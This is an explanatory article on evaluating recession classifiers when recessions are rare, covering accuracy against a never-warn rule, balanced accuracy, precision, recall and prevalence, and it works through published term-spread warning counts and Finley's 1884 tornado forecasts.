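# Evaluating recession classifiers: accuracy, precision, recall and resampling when recessions are rare

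## What a recession classifier is asked to predict

A recession classifier is a rule or statistical model that uses economic data to classify months or days as recession or expansion. Some classifiers label the current month, while others predict recessions that have not yet begun. Central bank staff and academic economists have been building them for decades, using inputs that range from the gap between two interest rates to a panel of more than a hundred monthly series.

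Recession classifiers are hard to evaluate because recessions are rare and there have been few of them. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, classifies 85 of the 719 months from January 1962 to November 2021 as recession months. Those months belong to eight separate recessions, or episodes. Counting a classifier's hits and misses requires defining what makes a month a recession month and which month or stretch of months the output refers to. Studies differ on the second definition, often without mentioning it.

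### Who dates recessions, and how late

The NBER has published business cycle dates since 1929, and since 1978 its Business Cycle Dating Committee has chosen them. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at monthly series such as employment, real personal income, consumer spending and industrial production, and applies no fixed formula. A very deep decline can qualify even if it is short, which is why the two-month collapse of spring 2020 counts as a recession. The official definition does not include the popular test of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession would have failed.

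The committee identifies peak and trough months. By its convention, a recession starts in the month after the peak and ends with the month of the trough, so the recession with a peak in February 2020 and a trough in April 2020 lasted two months. Some data providers use other conventions. The St. Louis Fed's *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States*, a series of ones and zeros, also counts the peak month as recession, and the bank publishes related series that use two other conventions. A typical sample has only a few dozen recession months, so one extra month per recession matters.

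The NBER's dating committee announces recessions months after they begin. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) reports a mean delay of 6.3 months after onset for the six recessions since 1978, ranging from 3 months for the recession that began in March 2020 to 11 months for the one that began in January 2008. (Each delay is one month longer in the NBER's own table, which counts from the peak.) The committee takes longer to announce that a recession has ended, between 8 and 21 months after the trough. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred so that it will not have to make major revisions later, and it has not changed an announced date since 1978.

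The delay makes the most recent labels provisional. On 1 July 2026 the St. Louis Fed series showed a zero for June 2026, but only because the committee had not announced a new peak. In the autumn of 2008 every month of that year was still labeled zero for the same reason, so a model trained on those labels would have learned to classify the worst downturn in decades as an expansion.

### Three targets that studies mix

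The simplest target is whether the economy is in recession this month. Michaillat's algorithm, which tracks unemployment and job vacancies, and the Sahm rule both have this target. The Sahm rule signals a recession once the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. The committee takes half a year to give the official answer, so a classifier with this target is useful to the extent that it gives the answer sooner. Michaillat recalls that two well-known models, which treat the economy as jumping between hidden states, failed to do this in the Great Recession. They signalled it in January 2009, a month after the committee had announced it.

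Other classifiers have a fixed horizon and predict whether the month exactly h months ahead will be a recession month. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025) uses this target with h set to 3, 6 and 12. The best-known public example is the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026), a chart that gives a 15.2% probability of recession in July 2027, based on interest rates in July 2026.

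With an onset target, the event is a recession starting at any time within the next h months. In *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov estimated a probability of about 51%, as of 15 April 2025, that a recession would start within a year. This figure is not comparable with the 15.2%, which is the probability that a single month is in recession and comes from a model that uses different interest rates.

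Four real months show how the labels come apart when h is 12:

| Month in which the forecast is made | Current month in recession? | Month 12 months ahead in recession? | Recession begins within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | yes | yes | no |
| September 1979 | no | no | yes |
| December 1989 | no | yes | yes |
| February 2009 | yes | no | no |

In March 1974 the economy was four months into a recession that lasted until March 1975. A warning given in March 1974 is correct under the fixed-horizon target, because the month a year ahead was still a recession month, but false under the onset target, because no new recession was about to begin. After September 1979, a recession began within five months but had ended by September 1980, so a warning given in September 1979 is correct under the onset target and false under the fixed-horizon target.

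Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators*, labelled the same days from 1962 to 2021 under both the onset target and the fixed-horizon target, using a twelve-month horizon. The labels disagree on only 5.5% of days, but most days are expansion under both definitions, and about a quarter of the days that are positive under the onset target are negative under the fixed-horizon target. Lahiri and Yang also tested one warning rule against both targets. It did better against the onset target over the whole sample, but better against the fixed-horizon target for the recessions of 1973–75 and 1990–91.

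The right target depends on who will use the forecast. Lahiri and Yang repeat an analogy from weather forecasting, in which a motorist setting out on a long drive cares more about whether it will snow at any time in the next eight hours than about whether it will snow in one particular hour. That favours the onset target. An investor who loses money by selling too early, however, may care a lot about exact timing. Either target is defensible if the study states its choice and nobody compares its scores with those of a study that used a different target.

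### Prevalence depends on the target and the window

Recession is the positive class, the rare one that the classifier is meant to find, and expansion is the negative class. If the target is recession onset, "positive" instead means that a recession is about to begin, and months inside a recession are usually negative. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are labeled positive, so it does not depend on the classifier.

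For the current-month target, prevalence is the share of months spent in recession. Billakanti and Shin count 36 recession months out of 420 from 1990 to 2024, or 8.6%. The four recessions in that period lasted 8, 8, 18 and 2 months, which adds up to 36 by the NBER's convention of leaving out the peak month. The St. Louis Fed series that Billakanti and Shin name as their source includes the peak months, which brings the total to 40 and the prevalence to 9.5%. Prevalence is higher in samples that start earlier, because recessions used to be more frequent. For example, 85 recession months out of 719 is 11.8%. The fixed-horizon target has practically the same prevalence as the current-month target, because it uses the same labels moved h months back.

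The onset target instead gives each recession about h positive months, whether the recession lasts two months or eighteen. With a window of h = 12 months, eight recessions give roughly 96 positive months out of 719, consistent with the 13.3% prevalence in Lahiri and Yang's daily data. The forecaster can change this share by choosing a different window. For the same eight recessions, a six-month window would make about 7% of the record positive, and an eighteen-month window about 20%.

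A study that reports a recession prevalence of 8.6% and one that reports 13.3% may be describing the same economy. Measures that depend on prevalence, such as precision (the share of warnings that turn out right), will differ between the studies even if their classifiers distinguish recessions from other periods equally well.

### From a score to four counts

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. The score, such as an estimated probability of recession, ranks cases from less to more alarming. Someone then picks a threshold, the score at which a warning goes out. Billakanti and Shin, for example, call a recession whenever the probability reaches a chosen threshold.

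Take an invented record of 100 months, of which 10 are recession months, so that prevalence is 10%. A model gives every month a probability, and its owner warns whenever the probability is 30% or more. Suppose this yields 15 warnings, of which 6 fall in recession months. Every month then lands in one of four cells, and the resulting table is the confusion matrix:

| | Recession month | Expansion month |
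|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 true positives (TP) | 9 false positives (FP) |
| No warning | 4 false negatives (FN) | 81 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed recession month. If the owner lowers the threshold to 20%, the model's probabilities stay the same but it gives more warnings, with perhaps 8 true positives, 24 false positives, 2 false negatives and 66 true negatives. The columns still add up to 10 and 90 because the threshold only moves months between the upper and lower rows and doesn't change what happened in the economy. The lower threshold catches two more recession months but adds fifteen false alarms, and the model's output alone is not enough to judge whether that is a good trade.

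### A warning rule with published counts

The running example from here on is a rule simple enough to check by hand. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, issued a warning on every day when the term spread was at or below a threshold. The term spread is the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes minus the yield on three-month Treasury bills. People watch it because banks borrow for short terms and lend for long ones, so a narrow or negative spread removes much of the incentive to lend, and a fall in lending tends to weaken the economy (Phillips, 2026, *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*).

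The rule has no coefficients to estimate. Its score is the spread itself, in percentage points. Unlike with a probability, a lower score signals a higher risk of recession, so raising the threshold produces more warnings. With a threshold of 0%, the rule warns only when the yield curve is flat or inverted, meaning ten-year notes yield no more than three-month bills.

Lahiri and Yang use the onset target with a twelve-month window, the horizon at which they find that the spread predicts best. Their data run from 2 January 1962 to 30 November 2021, so they exclude the inversion that began in November 2022 and lasted until 2025 without a recession following. They adjusted every month to exactly 22 daily observations, filling gaps by interpolation. This gives 22 × 719 = 15,818 observations, of which 2,104 are positive and 13,714 negative. The positive observations are the 263 days before each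 of the eight recessions, one day short of a year in the adjusted calendar.

They published the full confusion matrix at several thresholds, including these four:

| Warn when the spread is at or below | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,048 | 604 | 1,056 | 13,110 |
| 0.15% | 1,237 | 853 | 867 | 12,861 |
| 0.50% | 1,677 | 1,980 | 427 | 11,734 |
| 0.91% | 1,939 | 3,425 | 165 | 10,289 |

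Every row covers the same 15,818 days, of which 2,104 are positive (TP + FN). At 0.15%, the rule gives 2,090 warnings, almost as many as there are positive days. At 0% it gives fewer, and at 0.91% it gives more than two and a half times as many.

Not every false positive is a warning of a recession that never came. A day of inversion counts as correct here only if a recession starts in the following twelve months, so warnings that come too early or during a recession count as false positives. The spread fell early before the recession that began in January 2008. It also stayed low in the first months of the 1973–75 recession, and those days count as false positives under the onset target although the economy was shrinking. Phillips counts inversions by episode instead of by day and finds that a recession followed all eight from 1969 to 2020. The table's first row covers much the same history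 by day and has 604 false positives.

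## Why accuracy misleads when recessions are rare

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly, (TP + TN) / N, where N is the total number of cases. People tend to read it as a general grade. When the positive class is rare, though, accuracy can rank a useless rule above a useful one. The useless rule to compare against is the never-warn rule, the trivial classifier that labels every case "no recession". On the term spread data of Lahiri and Yang, the never-warn rule is right on all 13,714 negative days and wrong on all 2,104 positive days, so its accuracy is 86.7%. The four published thresholds compare with it as follows:

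| Warn when the spread is at or below | Positive days caught, of 2,104 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (never warn) | 0 | 86.7% |
| 0% | 1,048 | 89.5% |
| 0.15% | 1,237 | 89.1% |
| 0.50% | 1,677 | 84.8% |
| 0.91% | 1,939 | 77.3% |

The 0.91% rule catches 92% of the days on which a recession was less than a year away, but its accuracy is more than nine points lower than that of a rule that never warns. Among the four thresholds, accuracy falls each time recall rises. A forecaster who chose by accuracy alone would pick the 0% threshold, which misses half of the positive days and is less than three points more accurate than never warning.

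### Accuracy is a weighted average

Accuracy combines two success rates, one for each class, and weights each by the size of its class:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)

Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels correctly, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate, is the share of negative cases that it labels correctly. TP / N equals the share of all cases that are positive times recall, and TN / N equals the share that are negative times specificity. Accuracy is the sum of these two products.

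In the running example, accuracy is 0.133 times recall plus 0.867 times specificity. At the 0.91% threshold, recall is 92.2% and specificity is 75.0%, so they contribute 12.3 and 65.0 points to an accuracy of 77.3%. Even perfect recall would contribute only 13.3 points. Each extra point of false alarm rate lowers accuracy by 0.87 points, while each extra point of recall raises it by only 0.13, so it takes about 6.5 points of recall to offset one point of false alarm rate. Raising the threshold from 0% to 0.91% adds 42 points of recall, which raises accuracy by 5.6 points, and 21 points of false alarm rate, which lowers it by 17.8.

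Accuracy weights a classifier's success on each class by that class's share of the sample, so it can change while success on each class stays the same. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) held a hypothetical classifier's recall at 80% and its false alarm rate at 10% while lowering the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Its accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Over the same range, the accuracy of a rule that never warns of a recession rises from 50% to 99.9%. At a prevalence of 10%, close to that of US recessions, the never-warn rule is 90% accurate and the hypothetical classifier is 89% accurate.

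Prevalence varies enough across recession studies to affect whether a given accuracy beats the never-warn rule. That rule scores 86.7% on the twelve-month onset target, 88.2% for labeling the current month over the same period, and 91.4% in Billakanti and Shin's sample. A classifier with 90% accuracy therefore beats it in the first two settings but not in the third.

### Precision has to exceed one half

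The comparison with the never-warn rule reduces to a simple count. Start with no warnings and add them one at a time. A warning on a positive day turns a miss into a hit, which is one more correct label. A warning on a negative day turns a correct label into a false alarm, which is one fewer. Therefore:

accuracy − accuracy of the never-warn rule = (TP − FP) / N

The difference is positive only when true positives outnumber false positives, which means that more than half of the warnings are right. So a classifier beats the never-warn rule on accuracy exactly when its precision exceeds one half. The published counts bear this out:

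| Threshold | TP − FP | Gain over never warning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +444 | +2.8 points | 63.4% |
| 0.15% | +384 | +2.4 points | 59.2% |
| 0.50% | −303 | −1.9 points | 45.9% |
| 0.91% | −1,486 | −9.4 points | 36.1% |

A standard of one half is demanding for a rare event, and there is no particular economic reason to choose it. Only 13.3% of days in the sample are positive, so a warning at the 0.91% threshold is nearly three times as likely to be right as a warning on a random day. A bank deciding whether to set aside more money against bad loans might well want that warning.

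The same condition limits the false alarm rate. True positives outnumber false positives only if the false alarm rate is below recall times the ratio of positive to negative cases. That ratio is 0.153 here, so even a classifier that caught every positive day would be less accurate than the never-warn rule if it flagged more than 15.3% of the negative days. In Billakanti and Shin's sample, that limit is 9.4%.

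### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Weather forecasters had this argument long before anyone built a recession classifier. In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May he had stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts:

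| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate. Two months after he published them, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that Finley's method contained a "serious fallacy". Forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2% accurate and required no study of the weather. Finley's precision was 28%, because only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were correct. Changing all 100 to "no tornado" would have corrected 72 errors and introduced 28, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts, or 1.6 percentage points.

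Gilbert objected to the measure, and Finley's forecasts did have some skill. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have been right about twice, against Finley's 28 times. Stephenson also considers tossing a coin after each of Finley's tornado forecasts and withdrawing the forecast on tails, which would leave roughly as many forecasts as there were tornadoes. The remaining forecasts, with about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, would have an accuracy of 97.4%. This is higher than Finley's own accuracy, although they catch half as many tornadoes and use no new information. Any classifier with a precision below one half can raise its accuracy by discarding warnings at random, and it gains most by discarding all of them.

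Predictions in other fields have also been less accurate than always predicting the common outcome. *Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001-2010)* (2015) reports 93.8% accuracy for a decade of alerts about large solar flares, while issuing no alerts would have scored 97.8%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer screening case in which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the common class gave 97.68%.

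### Six recession models and one that never warned

Tehranian (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Catch Economic Recessions Using Economic and Market Sentiments?*, narrowed 75 economic and market series to 12 and used them to train six models on US data from January 1986 to June 2022. Three of the models were regressions. Probit and logit produce a probability, and the elastic net shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. Two others, random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees. The sixth was a small neural network.

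Tehranian tested the models on about a quarter of the months and reported accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is zero for a classifier that finds no positive cases.

| Model | Recession months flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 11 of 13 | 2 | 96.33% | 84.62% |
| Logit | 10 of 13 | 3 | 94.50% | 76.92% |
| Gradient boosting | 6 of 13 | 0 | 93.58% | 63.16% |
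| Random forest | 6 of 13 | 1 | 92.66% | 60.00% |
| Elastic net | 3 of 13 | 0 | 90.83% | 37.50% |
| Neural network | 0 of 14 | 0 | 87.27% | 0% |

Tehranian's neural network never warned of a recession, so it was correct only in the 96 expansion months of its 110-month test set, an accuracy of 87.27%. The other five models were tested on 109 months, where a rule that never warns would score 88.07%. The elastic net scored 90.83%, classifying three more months correctly than that rule.

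The six models rank in the same order by accuracy and by F1, but the gaps between them are very different. The elastic net, which missed ten recession months to the probit's two, is less than six points behind the probit on accuracy but 47 points behind on F1. The order can also differ between the two measures. Among the four term spread thresholds, accuracy is highest at 0% and F1 is highest at 0.15%.

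Neither number changes if the false positives and false negatives are swapped, so neither distinguishes between the two kinds of error. Tehranian recommends gradient boosting on the grounds that no recession occurred when it predicted a normal month, and that only about half of its recession calls were right. But his confusion matrices show that the model missed seven of the 13 recession months and gave no false alarms. The rows of these matrices must be the actual classes, because they add up to 96 and 13 for each of the first five models.

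The models would probably score lower in real forecasting. The most recent 25% of Tehranian's data contains only three recession months, counting the peak month, so a test set with 13 cannot be the most recent stretch. Months from the same recession must have been in both the training and test sets. Tehranian also found that the accuracy of the probit and logit models varied a lot when he repeated the test on different subsets.

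### When accuracy is acceptable

Accuracy gives a missed recession and a false alarm equal weight. It is a sensible measure for someone to whom the two errors are equally harmful, as long as the accuracy of a classifier that never warns of a recession appears beside it.

Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed recession as equally bad, which is a strong assumption, and people disagree even about which error is worse. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen ended the Army's tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed that predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. A central bank, by contrast, might well consider a missed recession worse than a false alarm.

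Some fields measure a method's accuracy relative to that of never warning. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (Barnes, Leka and colleagues, 2016) uses the Appleman skill score, which divides a method's gain in accuracy over always predicting the common class by the largest possible gain. When positives are the rare class, the score simplifies to (TP − FP) / (TP + FN). A perfect forecast scores 1, never warning scores 0, and a method less accurate than never warning scores below 0. For the largest solar flares in the paper's data, 93 cases out of 12,965, never warning is 99.3% accurate, so a method with 99% accuracy would score below 0. None of the methods compared scored above 0.4 for flares of any size.

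The four term spread thresholds score 0.21, 0.18, −0.14 and −0.71. The score of 0.21 means that the 0% rule makes 21% fewer errors than the never-warn rule, 1,660 against 2,104. For a user who considers a missed recession and a false alarm equally bad, that is a fair summary of how useful an inverted yield curve was over these six decades, and 0.91% would be a bad threshold.

### Balanced accuracy, a partial repair

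Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, whatever their size:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A rule that never warns of a recession has 0% recall and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A rule that always warns also scores 50%, as does random guessing on average. In a constructed example where 1% of cases are positive, Baygin and colleagues compared a rule that never flags anything with a screening model that finds 80 of 100 positive cases. The rule that flags nothing has higher accuracy (99.0% against 94.9%), but the screening model has higher balanced accuracy (87.5% against 50%).

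The idea dates from the Finley dispute. In November 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed scoring Finley by recall minus false alarm rate, which came to 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado would have scored zero. Lahiri and Yang use the same measure under the name Kuipers score. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which uses the name Youden's J, shows that adding one to the score and halving the result gives balanced accuracy. Finley's balanced accuracy was therefore 76%.

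In the running example, balanced accuracy reverses the order that accuracy gave. It is 72.7% at a threshold of 0%, 76.3% at 0.15%, 82.6% at 0.50% and 83.6% at 0.91%. The reason becomes clear from the extra warnings that each rise in the threshold produces:

| Rise in the threshold | Extra warnings | Share of them that are right | Change in accuracy | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
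| From never warning to 0% | 1,652 | 63.4% | +2.8 points | +22.7 points |
| From 0% to 0.15% | 438 | 43.2% | −0.4 points | +3.6 points |
| From 0.15% to 0.50% | 1,567 | 28.1% | −4.3 points | +6.3 points |
| From 0.50% to 0.91% | 1,707 | 15.3% | −7.5 points | +1.0 points |

Extra warnings raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. They raise balanced accuracy if the share that is right exceeds the prevalence, here 13.3%, which is the share expected from warnings on random days. Maximising accuracy therefore produces too few warnings for most purposes, while balanced accuracy can rise even when the extra warnings are barely better than random. The last 1,707 warnings in the table raise balanced accuracy, although 1,445 of them are false alarms.

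Balanced accuracy also leaves out precision. At 0.91%, where balanced accuracy is highest, 64% of the warnings are wrong. In Baygin and colleagues' screening example, balanced accuracy is 87.5% but precision is 13.9%, because a 5% false alarm rate among 9,900 negative cases produces 495 false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that helps doctors spot early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that a low false alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle.

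Balanced accuracy also makes an assumption about the relative importance of the two kinds of error. Catching one more positive day raises the score as much as 6.52 false alarms lower it, because there are 6.52 negative days for every positive one. Lahiri and Yang derive the same ratio for the Kuipers score and consider a preference for catching recessions suitable for rare events. But the size of that preference depends on the class counts. The ratio would be 10.7 in Billakanti and Shin's sample, so a forecaster who switched to that sample would give more weight to a missed recession month without having chosen to.

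## How to read precision and recall for recessions

Balanced accuracy can look good even when most of a classifier's warnings are wrong, so anyone who has to act on a recession warning needs to see precision and recall separately. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of recession cases that the classifier flagged. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of its warnings that were right.

In the running example, a warning is right if a recession began within the next twelve months. The four thresholds from the earlier tables give these pairs:

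| Warn when the spread is at or below | Recall | Precision | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.63 | The rule warned on half of the days in the year before a recession. When it warned, a recession began within a year about five times in eight. |
| 0.15% | 0.59 | 0.59 | The rule warned on about six in ten of those days, and about six in ten warnings were right. |
| 0.50% | 0.80 | 0.46 | The rule warned on four in five of those days, but a warning was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. |
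| 0.91% | 0.92 | 0.36 | The rule warned on more than nine in ten of those days, and nearly two warnings in three were wrong. |

These scores count days, not recessions. The curve inverted before all eight recessions, as Phillips found, but on only about half of the days in the run-up, so the rule's recall is 0.50.

Precision and recall differ only when the number of warnings differs from the number of positive days. At 0.15% the rule gives 2,090 warnings for 2,104 positive days, so the two scores are almost the same. At 0.91% it gives 5,364 warnings, so precision could not have exceeded 39% even if the rule had flagged every positive day. Lahiri and Yang call such forecasts biased because they predict the event more often than it happens. They argue that a forecaster who wants high recall for a rare event has to accept some bias.

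Lahiri and Yang also use the low precision to explain why professional forecasters seem to ignore the term spread when they estimate the chance of a recession, although it has repeatedly predicted recessions well in statistical models. They argue that at a recall of about 90%, precision is so low that the spread is an unattractive guide. This is a fair point about the 0.91% threshold, but it is less convincing about an outright inversion, where 63% of warnings were right.

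### The same false alarms, as 25% and as 64%

The false alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier flagged, FP / (FP + TN). At the 0.91% threshold, the classifier flagged 3,425 of the 13,714 negative days, a false alarm rate of 25%, but those false alarms made up 64% of its 5,364 warnings.

Negative days outnumber positive days by 6.5 to 1. Wrongly flagging a quarter of the negative days therefore produces 3,425 false positives, more than the 1,939 true positives from flagging nearly all of the positive days.

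The false alarm rate is the chance of a warning when no recession is about to begin. Someone who has just received a warning needs precision, which is the chance that a recession is about to begin given the warning. The false alarm rate also responds slowly to additional false alarms. Raising the rule's threshold from 0% to 0.91% adds 2,821 false alarms, which raises the false alarm rate from 4% to 25% and the share of wrong warnings from 37% to 64%.

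The term "false alarm rate" is also used for more than one measure. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gives a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings were wrong. In the terms used here, precision was 0.24, and the false alarm rate can't be calculated without a count of the occasions when no tornado came. A 2009 correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, says that the earlier paper should have used the word "ratio" and that its confusion matrix had the headings for forecasts and observed events swapped.

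Swapping those headings turns precision into recall. Tehranian also confuses the two in saying that only about half of the gradient boosting model's recession calls were right, because 6 of 13 was the model's recall.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

Recall and the false alarm rate each look at one class only, so neither depends on how common recessions are. Precision mixes the two classes. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a warning given a recession into the probability of a recession given a warning, makes the dependence exact:

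1. A random case is positive and flagged with probability recall × prevalence.
2. It is negative and flagged with probability false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence).
3. The sum of the two is the probability of a warning, and precision is the share of that sum that comes from the first.

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Of 1,000 typical days, about 133 are positive. With the 0.91% threshold, the rule flags 92% of these, or 122, and 25% of the 867 negative days, or 217. So 122 of its 339 warnings, or 36%, are right. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) derive precision this way in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* to work out a classifier's precision at any prevalence without collecting new data.

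Now keep recall at 0.92 and the false alarm rate at 0.25, and change only the prevalence:

| Prevalence | True positives per 1,000 cases | False positives per 1,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 125 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 184 | 200 | 0.48 |
| 13.3% | 122 | 217 | 0.36 |
| 8.6% | 79 | 229 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 46 | 238 | 0.16 |

The classifier separates the two classes equally well in every row. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that precision approaches zero as positives become rarer, unless the false alarm rate is exactly zero. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a classifier with perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1%. If there are 100 negatives for every positive, half of its detections are false.

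The formula is easier to use in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds that a warning is right = odds of a positive case × (recall / false alarm rate)

The last factor is the amount by which a warning multiplied the odds of a recession. It is 3.7 at the 0.91% threshold and 11.3 at 0%, where the curve inverts. A policymaker who starts from a different base rate can apply the same multiplier to the odds that rate implies, provided the spread still separates recessions from other periods as well as it did before.

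The base rate of recessions in the United States has changed a lot over time. By the NBER's averages, contractions lasted 21.6 months and expansions 26.6 months from 1854 to 1919, so the economy was in recession about 45% of the time. From 1945 to 2020 the averages were 10.3 and 64.2 months, or about 14% of the time in recession. If a classifier of the current month had a recall of 0.92 and a false alarm rate of 0.25 in both periods, its precision would be 0.75 in the first and 0.37 in the second.

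### The floor is prevalence

A forecaster who warns on random days flags positive and negative days at the same rate. Recall then equals the false alarm rate, the multiplier is 1, and precision equals prevalence. Warning every day also gives precision equal to prevalence, 13.3% in the running example, with 100% recall. A classifier whose precision is below prevalence is therefore worse than guessing. Billakanti and Shin likewise use the prevalence in their sample, 0.086, as the score of random guessing on their summary of precision across all thresholds.

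A precision of one half matters only as the threshold for beating the accuracy of a rule that never warns of recession. When prevalence is 13.3%, a precision of 0.36 is 2.7 times what picking at random would achieve on average. Between 1854 and 1919, the same precision would be worse than picking months at random, because more than 36% of months were in recession.

### Comparing precision across studies

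Two precision figures are comparable only if the prevalence behind them is the same. Lahiri and Yang's own results show how far a change of target can move the number. They repeated their analysis for recessions that begin within 6 and within 18 months, and for each window they picked the threshold that did best on a score favouring recall. The last column below uses the odds formula to restate each precision at a common prevalence of 13.3%:

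| Recession begins within | Prevalence | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Precision restated at 13.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 6.6% | 0.37% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 12 months | 13.3% | 0.91% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 18 months | about 20% | 1.00% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Precision rises from 0.36 at 12 months to 0.48 at 18 months entirely because the target is wider. The 6-month rule has the lowest precision of the three, but the highest when prevalence is equal. That lead is partly due to its stricter threshold, which catches fewer positive days.

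Precision also can't be compared directly across time periods when prevalence differs. Lahiri and Yang's precision at the 0.91% threshold was 0.34 with data from January 1962 to February 2019 and 0.36 with data up to November 2021. The longer sample includes the year before the 2020 recession, which raises prevalence from 12.2% to 13.3%. At 13.3% prevalence, the earlier precision would be between 0.36 and 0.37, so the later figure is not an improvement. The same caution applies to comparisons between countries, such as Germany and the United States, because countries differ in how often they have recessions.

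Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose routinely restating precision in this way, with one reference prevalence for all the periods or groups being compared. They were motivated by a fraud detection system whose precision-based score fell over time while fraud itself became rarer, so the score alone could not show whether the system had got worse. They also point out that deleting a random half of the positive cases would leave recall and the false alarm rate unchanged but lower precision. In the running example, at 0.91%, precision would fall from 36% to 22%.

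A forecaster needs the prevalence of recessions in the years ahead, which nobody knows. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends using the share of positives expected in the population where the classifier will be used, and possibly several values. A study of recessions could reasonably report precision at prevalences of 8%, 13% and 20%. Brabec and colleagues prefer to plot such scores over a range of class ratios rather than tabulate them for a single one. Studies should also always state the class ratio of the test data, as Brabec and colleagues recommend.

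Restating precision corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same from one period to the next, and they may not. The running example's data end in 2021, before the long inversion that began in November 2022 and was not followed by a recession. If the curve was inverted every day from then through December 2024, about 570 days in the adjusted calendar, adding the period from December 2021 to December 2024 to the sample lowers precision at the 0% threshold from 63% to about 47%, while recall stays at 50%. Lower prevalence explains little more than one of those sixteen points, and the rest comes from the rise in the false alarm rate from 4.4% to about 8%.

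It is unclear whether that reflects a lasting change. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), a blog post on new research by the economists Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara, lists several possible explanations, including a changed economy, missing variables and chance. Chinn and Ferrara's preferred model adds the debt service ratio, a measure of how heavily debt payments weigh on borrowers. Estimated on data from before 2020, it identifies the three recessions from 1990 to 2009 and does not signal one for 2024. But they published it after the expected recession had not occurred, so its correct result for 2024 is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand.

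### Three common misreadings

Precision and recall can be calculated for either class, and they nearly always look better for expansions than for recessions. At the 0% threshold, 92.5% of the days without a warning were negative, and the rule gave no warning on 95.6% of the negative days. Someone could truthfully advertise "93% precision and 96% recall" for a rule that misses half of the days before a recession. A rule that never warns would have 87% precision and 100% recall for expansions.

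A paper can accidentally report the precision and recall for expansions as those for recessions. The function *precision_recall_fscore_support* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, can return the scores for both classes, sorted by label. With the usual coding of 0 for expansion and 1 for recession, the expansion score comes first. The function also returns the number of actual cases in each class, and the class with many more cases is expansion.

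Recall can mislead when quoted alone, because any rule can reach 100% by warning often enough. At a threshold of 2.91%, Lahiri and Yang's rule catches all 2,104 positive days, but it warns on 87% of all days. Its precision is 15%, barely above what warning every day would give.

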